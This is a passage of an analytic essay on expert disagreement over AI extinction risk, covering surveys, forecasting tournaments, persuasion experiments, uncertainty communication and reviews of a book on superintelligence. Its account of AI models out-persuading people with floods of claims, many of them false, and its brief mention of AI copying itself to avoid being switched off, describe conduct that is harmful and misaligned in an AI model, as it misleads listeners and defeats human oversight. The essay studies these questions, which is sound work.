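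All the guests also come from one podcast, whose host chose them. The reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about the guests' private reasoning.

They do point out that the adversarial collaboration also found disagreements mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. In that collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues found another difference that the podcast study couldn't have detected. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. Two people could therefore accept every premise of an argument and still disagree about how much it should change their minds.

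### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation for some of the skepticism: many AI experts don't know the basic ideas. He asked 111 of them, about two-thirds of them academics, how well they knew several AI safety terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

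About 63% of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, the concept Pinker is suspected of overlooking, or had only heard the name. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such terms. For example, 41% of those who knew little about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

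The correlations are weak, though. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Selection could explain much of the correlation. About a tenth of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. People already worried about AI are more likely to join such a fellowship, where they learn the vocabulary.

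On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' agreement that the risks were overstated was about 1.75 points lower than the others'. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was also two points higher, a rough calculation shows that these differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17 between familiarity and agreement, even if the two were unrelated among everyone else.

The safety researchers, however, knew less than the academics about some standard topics in machine learning. Experts who knew more about one of those topics, Markov random fields, were more likely to say that human-level AI was too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A skeptic could use this to argue that *concern* comes from ignorance.

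Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of three passages about technological risk or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no detectable effect on their answers. Each passage took less than five minutes to read, so this is weak evidence against the idea that skepticism comes from ignorance. The skeptics who spent 80 hours on the subject provide better evidence, although they were far from typical. Some of the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey might well change their minds if they learned more.

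Only about 10% of the people contacted for the survey responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even among these respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated. But 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, which means many respondents must hold some version of both views.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*.

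| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts assigned these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' forecasts by a likelihood ratio of about 65. The true ratio is much lower because the same rapid progress in AI produced all four, but the experts still clearly did better on this subject.

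Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. For example, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Most importantly for the dispute about AI, participants who forecast the near future accurately were no more likely to hold one view of existential risk than another.

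The Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel in November 2025 to track experts' predictions of AI progress. The next batch of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual work. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result would again favor the experts' forecasts on the speed of progress, but it wouldn't show whether such AI is dangerous.

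### What faster progress can settle

In 2023 both skeptics and concerned experts already expected very powerful AI by the end of the century, so AI's progress since then has mostly confirmed something they agreed about. The skeptics also said in advance that some achievements would barely change their estimates. The median skeptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10% if it didn't. Advocates therefore shouldn't expect another mathematical breakthrough to change these skeptics' views much.

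Skeptics may have underestimated how much AI progress ought to matter to their views. Some relied heavily on the idea that AI won't become dangerous enough by 2100. One skeptic, alias James, said that his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. If the AI that James expected in one of those centuries arrives in this one, he should expect some of the risk sooner too. A skeptic who thinks that AI won't want to harm people, or that killing everyone is extremely hard, has much less reason to change their mind because of such progress.

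More capable systems do make it easier to investigate the causes, because researchers can observe what such systems do when they have the chance to resist their developers. The METR question covers only part of this, namely whether an AI is *able* to copy itself and avoid being switched off. Even if it is, the two groups would still disagree about whether it would try.

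## What experiments show about changing minds

The skeptics who barely changed their estimates after eight weeks of debate were unusually well informed. People more often encounter the case for AI risk in a single essay or a few headlines. Experiments suggest that such brief exposure changes some minds, though usually by a small amount.

### Four essays about AI risk

In 2016 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog to read an essay and then rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He assigned the essays by the last digit of each reader's birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous: one from the website Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander, and one each by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a computer simulation, and served as a control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly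 sure who had written theirs.

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern rose by about half a point on average after they read essays about AI. The essays raised concern significantly more than the control did, but didn't differ significantly from one another. Readers who knew only a little about the subject became 0.8 points more concerned, which wasn't clearly different from the increase among other readers. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

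Alexander also asked how likely readers thought each step of the argument was, again on a ten-point scale (so 5.7 doesn't mean 57%).

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
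| A hostile superintelligence defeats humanity | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays stressed different steps, but Alexander found little sign that each was most persuasive on the steps it argued for most. He suggested that people who became more worried about AI in general may have raised their ratings for every step, though he thought the data were too noisy to be sure. If he is right, their opinions about the premises followed from their general impression.

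That need not be irrational, since someone who learns from any of the essays that serious people worry about AI has some reason to think every step a little more likely. The essays also made many of the same points. More strangely, one reader found four people in the data who gave the highest possible score to human-level AI arriving within a century, turning hostile and winning, yet rated their own concern at 1 or 2. Another reader noted that one question had asked people to assume that nobody made a particular effort to prevent the disaster, so perhaps these four expected someone else to prevent it.

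An experimenter could test whether an essay's premises are what persuade readers by giving people the same essay with one premise missing, or by persuading them first and then refuting a premise. The result would matter for Kendiukhov's claim about the book, because a reader whose concern comes from a general impression might stay concerned after a critic refuted 95% of the arguments, whether or not the conclusion was still credible.

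Cantor told readers of his essay that they probably expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to realize that making paperclips was a stupid goal. One reader had never expected this, felt patronized, and stopped reading. Cantor replied that he had assumed most readers would raise the objection, and perhaps most did. A writer with thousands of readers has to guess what they think, and will annoy some of them by guessing wrong.

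### Who took part

In his invitation, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, Alexander especially encouraged people who thought AI risk was stupid to take part. But his participants were readers of a blog that often discussed AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and 60% knew it at least fairly well. The half-point result may not mean much for people who don't read blogs about AI.

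By one commenter's count, 3,627 people completed the first survey but only 2,347 completed the second. If everyone who dropped out had gone back to their old opinion, about 43% of the original effect would have lasted the month, rather than two-thirds.

Another commenter suspected that participants had overstated slightly how convinced they were, out of politeness, because they had just read an openly persuasive essay on the blog of a writer they liked. Alexander had asked only half of the participants for their opinions beforehand, so the others had no earlier number to raise, and both halves gave similar answers after reading. The commenter replied that people can be polite without remembering a number. This seems right, and politeness could explain a good part of a shift as small as half a point.

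Experiments with shorter messages have had mixed results. The short passages that Field gave to AI experts had no detectable effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested news headlines on the general public in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasized its benefits. Those about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

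This is direct evidence against one part of the Distraction Argument, at least with respect to the public's worries. Politicians and funders might still be distracted. The experiments also didn't test whether the argument for AI risk persuades anyone, because a headline gives readers hardly any premises to accept or reject. And they didn't single out people who had studied the argument and rejected it.

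### Persuading with facts

The largest recent persuasion experiments are about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues with a total of 76,977 British adults. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text with a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again.

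The researchers tried eight persuasive strategies, and giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Models told to do this moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that psychologists had recommended, appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out their experiences in a sympathetic conversation, did worse than that simple instruction.

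Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average. In one version of this test, researchers gave the model the participant's own explanation of their opinion before the conversation began, and even that never added more than a point. This is some evidence against the view that persuasion depends mainly on knowing exactly why the other person disagrees. However, a model can pick up a person's reasons during the conversation, so the models without this information may have soon caught up. Most people are also less committed to their opinions about, say, transport policy than a superforecaster is to an estimate of extinction risk after 80 hours of study.

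Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the models' claims using an AI system whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and judged 81% of the claims to be accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

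The conversations that combined the most persuasive methods contained about 22 checkable claims, compared with an average of about 6, and the share of inaccurate ones rose from 16% to 30%. A listener therefore heard about seven false claims instead of one, but also about sixteen true claims instead of five.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model producing more and more claims may run out of reliable facts and start using less reliable ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims than when they told it to use real information, but it was no more persuasive. So the false claims were probably a by-product of making many claims. That is mildly reassuring about what persuades people, but they may still end up believing false claims.

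### Debaters against machines

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they used about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but weren't significantly more persuasive than before. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 55 words that took about a minute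 and a half each, instead of nearly 300 words written almost instantly.

Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75%. The researchers never changed the number of claims by itself, so this doesn't prove that it was the cause. The slower AI also wrote shorter messages and gave people more time to think of objections.

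More claims could persuade more people in several ways. Each claim might add a little support, a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell which of these was happening. The difference matters here because if a single premise persuaded a listener, somebody could later examine and refute it. A listener who was impressed by the list's length may not have accepted any particular premise, so refuting a few might make little difference.

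The listeners were also very bad at noticing errors. They were barely more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when more of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

AI could get people to act as well as agree. The researchers compared it with professional fundraisers whose firm had collected money for Save the Children for years, and let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised 7 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did, and the AI raised 21 pence more.

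Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o lasted a month. The effect on Alexander's readers faded less, but nobody knows whether it lasted ten months.

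The participants were paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, which is more attention than most advocates get. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans. This result may be less encouraging for advocates facing skeptics about AI risk, because people who oppose a policy in a survey, unlike those skeptics, may never have heard the case for the policy.

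### Why being convinced is weak evidence

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, then finding a case convincing tells them little about whether it is sound. Suppose a case packed with facts convinces 50% of ordinary listeners if it is sound and 45% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1. A listener who gave the case an even chance of being sound and then found it convincing should raise that chance only to 53%. Suppose a specialist who can check the facts finds 60% of sound cases convincing and 15% of unsound ones. The ratio is 4, and the specialist should go from 50% to 80%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

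The experiments therefore support Alexander's policy of not giving in to every clever argument in a field he doesn't know. They support the same caution about reassuring arguments, because a smooth speaker with thirty facts about why AI is harmless should have much the same effect on an audience that can't check them.

Conversely, if the ordinary listener in this example hears the case and isn't convinced, the chance that it is sound should fall only from 50% to 48%. So we learn very little about whether the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is sound from the fact that many readers were alarmed or that many were unmoved.

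None of these experiments tested an argument that was wrong about everything, the kind the skeptic on LessWrong had in mind. But many people changed their minds after hearing arguments that were wrong about a lot. An advocate loses trust when a reader discovers an error, but most readers don't check for errors. Those who do are disproportionately the informed skeptics an advocate might most want to persuade, so a case can become more convincing to the public while becoming less convincing to those skeptics.

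### Answering the other side

Advocates can also choose between a one-sided message, which gives only the case in favor, and a two-sided message, which also includes an opposing argument. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 107 studies that compared the two, with 20,111 participants. The average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuading people was −0.002, which is practically zero.

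This average combines two kinds of message. An advocate might write that developers may find AI easy to control and then explain why this is unlikely, or might mention the possibility and move on. When researchers separate the two, they find that answering the opposing argument is on average somewhat more persuasive than leaving it out, while mentioning it without an answer is somewhat less persuasive.

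Leaving an objection unanswered reduces persuasion only slightly. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's data, the effect is a correlation of no more than about 0.05. If the messages persuade half of all readers overall, that is roughly the difference between persuading 52.5% of them and 47.5%. The effect varies much more between studies. Using all 107 studies, O'Keefe and Hoeken estimated that the true effect in a new, similar study could be anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.27. At the low end, the two-sided message would persuade about 36% of readers and the one-sided message 64%, and at the high end these figures would be roughly reversed. The average is therefore a poor guide to how an advocate's next audience will respond.

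O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at thirty choices of this kind, using 1,149 studies. Only two gave an advantage consistent enough for the likely range to exclude zero. One was including more evidence, with an average correlation of 0.23, which fits the experiments with AI. The other was a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something slightly confusing, such as giving a price in pennies, and immediately adds that it's a bargain. Using strong arguments instead of weak ones had an average correlation of 0.19, but the likely range included zero. (Experimenters often choose their "strong" arguments by asking people which ones they find convincing, so even this isn't a test of soundness.)

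Two other results are relevant to a book that says everyone will die. Stronger threats were slightly more persuasive than weaker ones on average (a correlation of 0.10), but the likely range ran from −0.40 to 0.55, so a stronger threat could easily backfire. Telling people that the recommended action would work had a correlation of 0.20 with persuasion. That range also included zero, but an advocate who has to choose should probably spend less time making the disaster more frightening and more time explaining why a treaty could prevent it.

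None of these numbers measures how persuasive a message is on its own. Comparing two excellent messages will give a correlation near zero if they are equally persuasive.

### Admitting uncertainty

Many experts fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text containing an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a range or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

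| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in its authors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly affect either kind of trust, while the sentence lowered both. In a second experiment, the sentence again lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. The researchers also doubled and halved the size of the uncertainty, which made surprisingly little difference. People's existing beliefs about the subject affected how far they trusted the number, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

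Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found the same pattern during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their first study had 10,519 participants from several countries. A vague admission of uncertainty lowered trust in the information in both studies, but lowered trust in its source in only one. They advise against replacing a known range with a general remark that there is some uncertainty.

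The results may be mixed partly because trust has several parts. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. The two effects could easily cancel out when an experimenter asks only how trustworthy the source is.

Admitting uncertainty early can also limit a later loss of trust. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) describe an experiment in which people read either a confident or an uncertain statement from an official about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked. When they all learned that the vaccine worked less well than the official had said, trust fell less among those who had read the uncertain version.

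Gretton and Mastroianni also distinguish uncertainty about a number from disagreement between experts, which people usually react to more negatively. For instance, people who read that researchers disagreed about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less. But showing that experts agree can also backfire. In a study of environmental policy, it increased support only among people who already trusted scientists, and it reduced support among those who distrusted them, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. A long list of famous signatories under a statement about AI could likewise put off some of the skeptics it was meant to impress.

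Advocates who warn about AI risk should be careful about applying these results. Most concern official figures or medical advice, not forecasts of something that has never happened. An official who gives a range for unemployment still sounds like someone who has measured it, whereas a range of 5–90% for human extinction may sound like a guess.

The closest case to Kendiukhov's sentence is probably a German study, also described by Gretton and Mastroianni, in which a scientist estimated how common long COVID is and added that the result was "of limited significance". People trusted this scientist less than one who left out the remark, though they didn't rate the scientist as less competent or honest. Readers may find it harder to forgive Kendiukhov, who cast doubt on nearly all of the support for a conclusion but kept the conclusion, whereas the scientist cast doubt on the estimate itself.

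## How confident advocates should be, and sound

An advocate may be more or less confident in a conclusion than the evidence justifies, and may sound more or less confident to an audience than they are.

Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari recalled in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025). If he meant it, he was more confident than his evidence allowed. The doctors who saw "no evidence" of the coronavirus spreading between humans sounded more reassuring than their evidence allowed, whatever they privately thought. Some people sound less confident than they are. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing they said was that future AIs might help Iranians make nuclear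 material.

None of these mismatches shows whether the conclusion is true. As Shariatmadari points out, a person can be overconfident and inconsistent, repeatedly predict doom, and still be right.

### When informed people disagree

Advocates have to consider other informed people's disagreement as part of the evidence. The philosopher David Christensen describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and been right equally often. This time, one calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

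Adam Elga defends a general version called the equal-weight view. On this view, when you disagree with someone, your confidence that you're right should match the probability you would have given, before hearing anyone's answer, to being right if the two of you disagreed. With an equally reliable friend, that's 50%.

Elga's main argument is that if one friend always gave their own answer a little extra weight, then after a hundred disagreements they would conclude that they were better at arithmetic, without having checked a single bill. Nobody can learn that they are better at arithmetic just from another person disagreeing with them.

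Thomas Kelly objected that the equal-weight view doesn't account for how well each person reasoned. Suppose the weather data support a 20% chance of rain. Fay reads them correctly and says 20%, while Gus misreads them and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, although the data don't support that number. On Kelly's original, steadfast view, Fay can stay at 20%, because Gus's mistake doesn't change what the data support.

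The trouble with this is that Gus also thinks he read the data correctly. Steadfastness is good advice for whichever of them is right, but neither can tell from the inside who that is. Kelly later moved some way towards his opponents, and now counts other people's judgments as evidence to weigh alongside the original data. (The equal-weight view has an awkward problem of its own: many good philosophers reject it, so its supporters should apparently become less confident in it.)

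Elga also thinks the equal-weight view requires less deference in messy disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has much reason to consider the other equally reliable about it. Soares and a typical AI skeptic likewise disagree about how training works, how much intelligence matters in a conflict, and how competent governments are. But this exemption is dangerous to claim, since anyone with enough unusual opinions could use it to ignore everyone who doesn't share them. A forecasting record helps here because it measures reliability independently of agreement.

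In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics, most of them superforecasters, hardly changed their estimates. Some people concluded that if a long argument about the future fails to persuade careful people with good records, it probably isn't good enough to justify high confidence. But the skeptics might share a blind spot. They earned their records mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, where forecasters usually do well by assuming that nothing unprecedented will happen. The institute had also picked them because they were skeptical.

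The effect of the blind spot is easy to underestimate. Suppose a sound argument has a 60% chance of moving any one forecaster, and an unsound one has a 20% chance. A reader starts with even odds that the argument is sound, then learns that it moved none of the eleven forecasters.

| Chance that a shared blind spot would keep everyone unmoved | Credence after one unmoved forecaster | Credence after eleven |
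|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | less than 0.1% |
| 10% | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 48% |

If eleven forecasters judged the case independently and all remained unmoved, that would come close to refuting it. But with even a 10% chance that they share a blind spot, the eleven are no stronger evidence than one. Their doubt is therefore far from a refutation, though it should still make the reader less confident.

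Any group that fails to persuade another can say that the other has a blind spot, so an advocate who says this should specify the blind spot and look for signs of it elsewhere. One sign in the advocates' favor is that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. But the concerned participants may have a blind spot too, because many of them belong to a community that rewards people for following long arguments to strange conclusions.

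The same reasoning should make skeptics less certain. They had eight weeks to persuade well-informed people with their arguments for safety, and mostly failed. At the end of the collaboration, the median concerned participant was at 20% and the median skeptic at 0.12%. If they gave each other equal weight by averaging the percentages, both would move to about 10%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives about 1.7%, which is still about fourteen times the skeptic's original estimate. A skeptic who cites expert disagreement to argue that advocates are overconfident, but stays at 0.12%, has applied the argument to only one side.

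### Near-certainty and the reviewers who reject it

Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares puts it above 95%. A 95% chance is odds of 19 to 1 and a 99.5% chance is odds of 199 to 1, so justifying Yudkowsky's figure takes evidence about ten times as strong as justifying 95%, although the percentages sound alike. Soares dislikes the word "risk". He thinks people in a car heading for a cliff should be shouting at the driver to stop, not discussing the risks of gravity.

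A defender of the book can answer that its thesis is about what a superintelligence would do, not about how confident anybody should be. The distinction is fair, but readers can still infer something about the authors' confidence from a title that doesn't include "probably".

Several reviewers who take the danger seriously have rejected this level of certainty. Buck Shlegeris, who recommended the book to lay readers, is fairly sympathetic to the thesis with its conditions attached. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he complains that the book often states or implies the title without those conditions. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers may spend years working with fairly powerful AI and watching it misbehave. The unconditional claim requires the extra premise that none of this will make enough difference. Shlegeris thinks those years offer many chances to reduce the risk, and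 that the book says almost nothing about why they wouldn't.

One of his commenters thought this was asking too much. The commenter compared today's AI safety science to alchemy, and said that hoping AI will help researchers catch up is like planning to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. On that view, advocates should mainly tell readers that the plan is alarming. That is probably right, but an alarming plan can still have a one-in-two chance of working.

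In *More Was Possible*, Collier identifies a different missing premise. She thinks near-certainty requires a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from AI weaker than people to AI far stronger. If progress is more gradual, developers get more than one attempt, and what they learn from weaker systems may help with stronger ones. The book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier doesn't believe him.

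The book argues that AI will have alien values partly because companies "grow" it through training and don't design it by hand. But Collier points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to design AI by hand. She calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence." If he would have been just as confident either way, the fact that companies grow AI can't be much of a reason for his confidence. He may have another reason that covers both cases, such as expecting an AI's values to change drastically as it improves itself. If so, the book should have defended that reason.

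The philosopher William MacAskill has estimated existential risk from AI at 1–10%. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says he favors an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little. He worries that the book's message will lead people to neglect the easier measures, to accept bad trade-offs such as concentrating AI development in very few hands, or to despair because they think a ban will never happen.

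MacAskill's evidence is a conversation with someone who took AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a dumb idea, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that an article Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* was largely responsible. This is only one anecdote, and he is agnostic about whether the authors' campaign does more good than harm. He also says that the danger of despair does not excuse misleading people about one's views.

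Shlegeris made what may be the most useful criticism in the same exchange. He said the claims that matter most for decisions are much weaker than the book's thesis: that the situation is dangerous, that the companies are behaving irresponsibly, and that governments should get involved. He and MacAskill accept a good deal of this. But the book emphasizes its thesis, which they think it fails to justify, and its defenders are then surprised when reviewers respond to that thesis.

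### Soares's case for candor

Someone who believes the chance of catastrophe is above 95% can't honestly say 10%, even if 10% would be enough to justify the policy. Soares's essay is about this problem. He thinks many people who work on AI policy privately fear extinction but talk about something milder because they expect the truth to be badly received. He says listeners notice their embarrassment and conclude that the belief is embarrassing. He calls this understatement cowardice. His criticism is of what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that arrogance puts people off.

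The dinner is one of his examples. After the remark about Iranians, the official replied that he had much bigger worries. He said AI might improve itself until it wiped everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

Soares also describes how people responded when asked to endorse the book. MIRI approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. People with a slight personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. He acknowledges that few of the celebrities he emailed cold wrote back, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment.

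This is decent evidence that a blunt book doesn't repel serious people. It's weaker evidence that bluntness works better, because nobody sent the same people a milder book, and an endorser may think the subject is important without believing the title. One commenter on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), the essay's LessWrong version, made a similar point, that the dinner shows which concerns an official was ready to hear but not how confidently to voice them.

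The essay's other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have made AI companies file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, one of its drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived, while Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as if AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares thinks that was natural, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admits that he and his friend each saw the episode as confirming what they already believed, so it couldn't show which of them was right.

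A commenter thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it. Soares replied that he remembered telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public conversation, though he added that this might be hindsight. The commenter also thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved. Soares said congressional staff had already been receptive in the summer of 2023.

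The best evidence for his side came from someone who had worked for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The campaigner used to think that people who joined for other reasons would eventually start worrying about extinction. They persuaded the organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The campaigner now wants extinction at the center of everything PauseAI does. These campaigns might have failed for other reasons, but their failure is evidence against the assumption that a milder message always wins support more easily.

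The most convincing objection in the discussion is to treating a belief as obvious. One commenter agreed that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to act as if something is obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Listeners then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and they lose the chance to say that it isn't obvious and ask why anyone would believe it. An advocate who wants to know why skeptics disagree needs to hear that question. Soares accepted that advocates should take account of what their listeners believe, and said he had never meant that they should pretend to find things obvious.

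Another commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at around 25%, said they can't honestly announce that the race is ridiculous and should stop, because a badly managed stop could leave the world worse off. The commenter compared such an announcement to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's rule had to end. The leftists were right in a sense, but a great deal depended on how it ended.

Soares's advice holds up against most of this because he wants people to state the danger as they see it, which doesn't require near certainty. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can say plainly and sincerely that a one-in-four chance of losing everything is outrageous. His essay makes a good case for expressing as much worry as you feel, but it can't establish how much worry is justified.

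### What happened to nuclear winter

The nuclear-winter debate shows what can happen when advocates base a strong conclusion on early numbers. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke that fires in a nuclear war would produce. Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist, realized that the smoke could block enough sunlight to cause severe cold. He joined Carl Sagan and three NASA scientists to calculate how cold it could get, as Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) recounts. Scientists call their study TTAPS, after the authors' initials.

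TTAPS, published in *Science* in December 1983, predicted that a 5,000-megaton war would cool continental interiors to between −15 and −25 °C. It also found that a war of only 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds or the warmth of the oceans, and TTAPS acknowledged large uncertainties.

Sagan (1983) drew the policy conclusions in *Foreign Affairs*. He began by saying that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others. He proposed cutting the world's nuclear weapons to fewer than 1,000, to keep any war below the level that might cause a nuclear winter. He also raised the possibility of human extinction.

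Better models soon produced milder results. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model with winds and oceans and concluded that the global apocalypse was extremely unlikely, though they still thought the damage to farming could be terrible. Other critics were less careful to mention the danger to farming. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (November 1986), Seitz opened with Sagan's sentence about standards of evidence, attacked the 100-megaton claim, and declared the theory dead. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes George Rathjens of MIT calling nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel saying that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity".

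A public test came in January 1991. As war began in the Persian Gulf, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi forces then set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the Gulf at noon and cooled it by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan later listed the prediction among his own mistakes.

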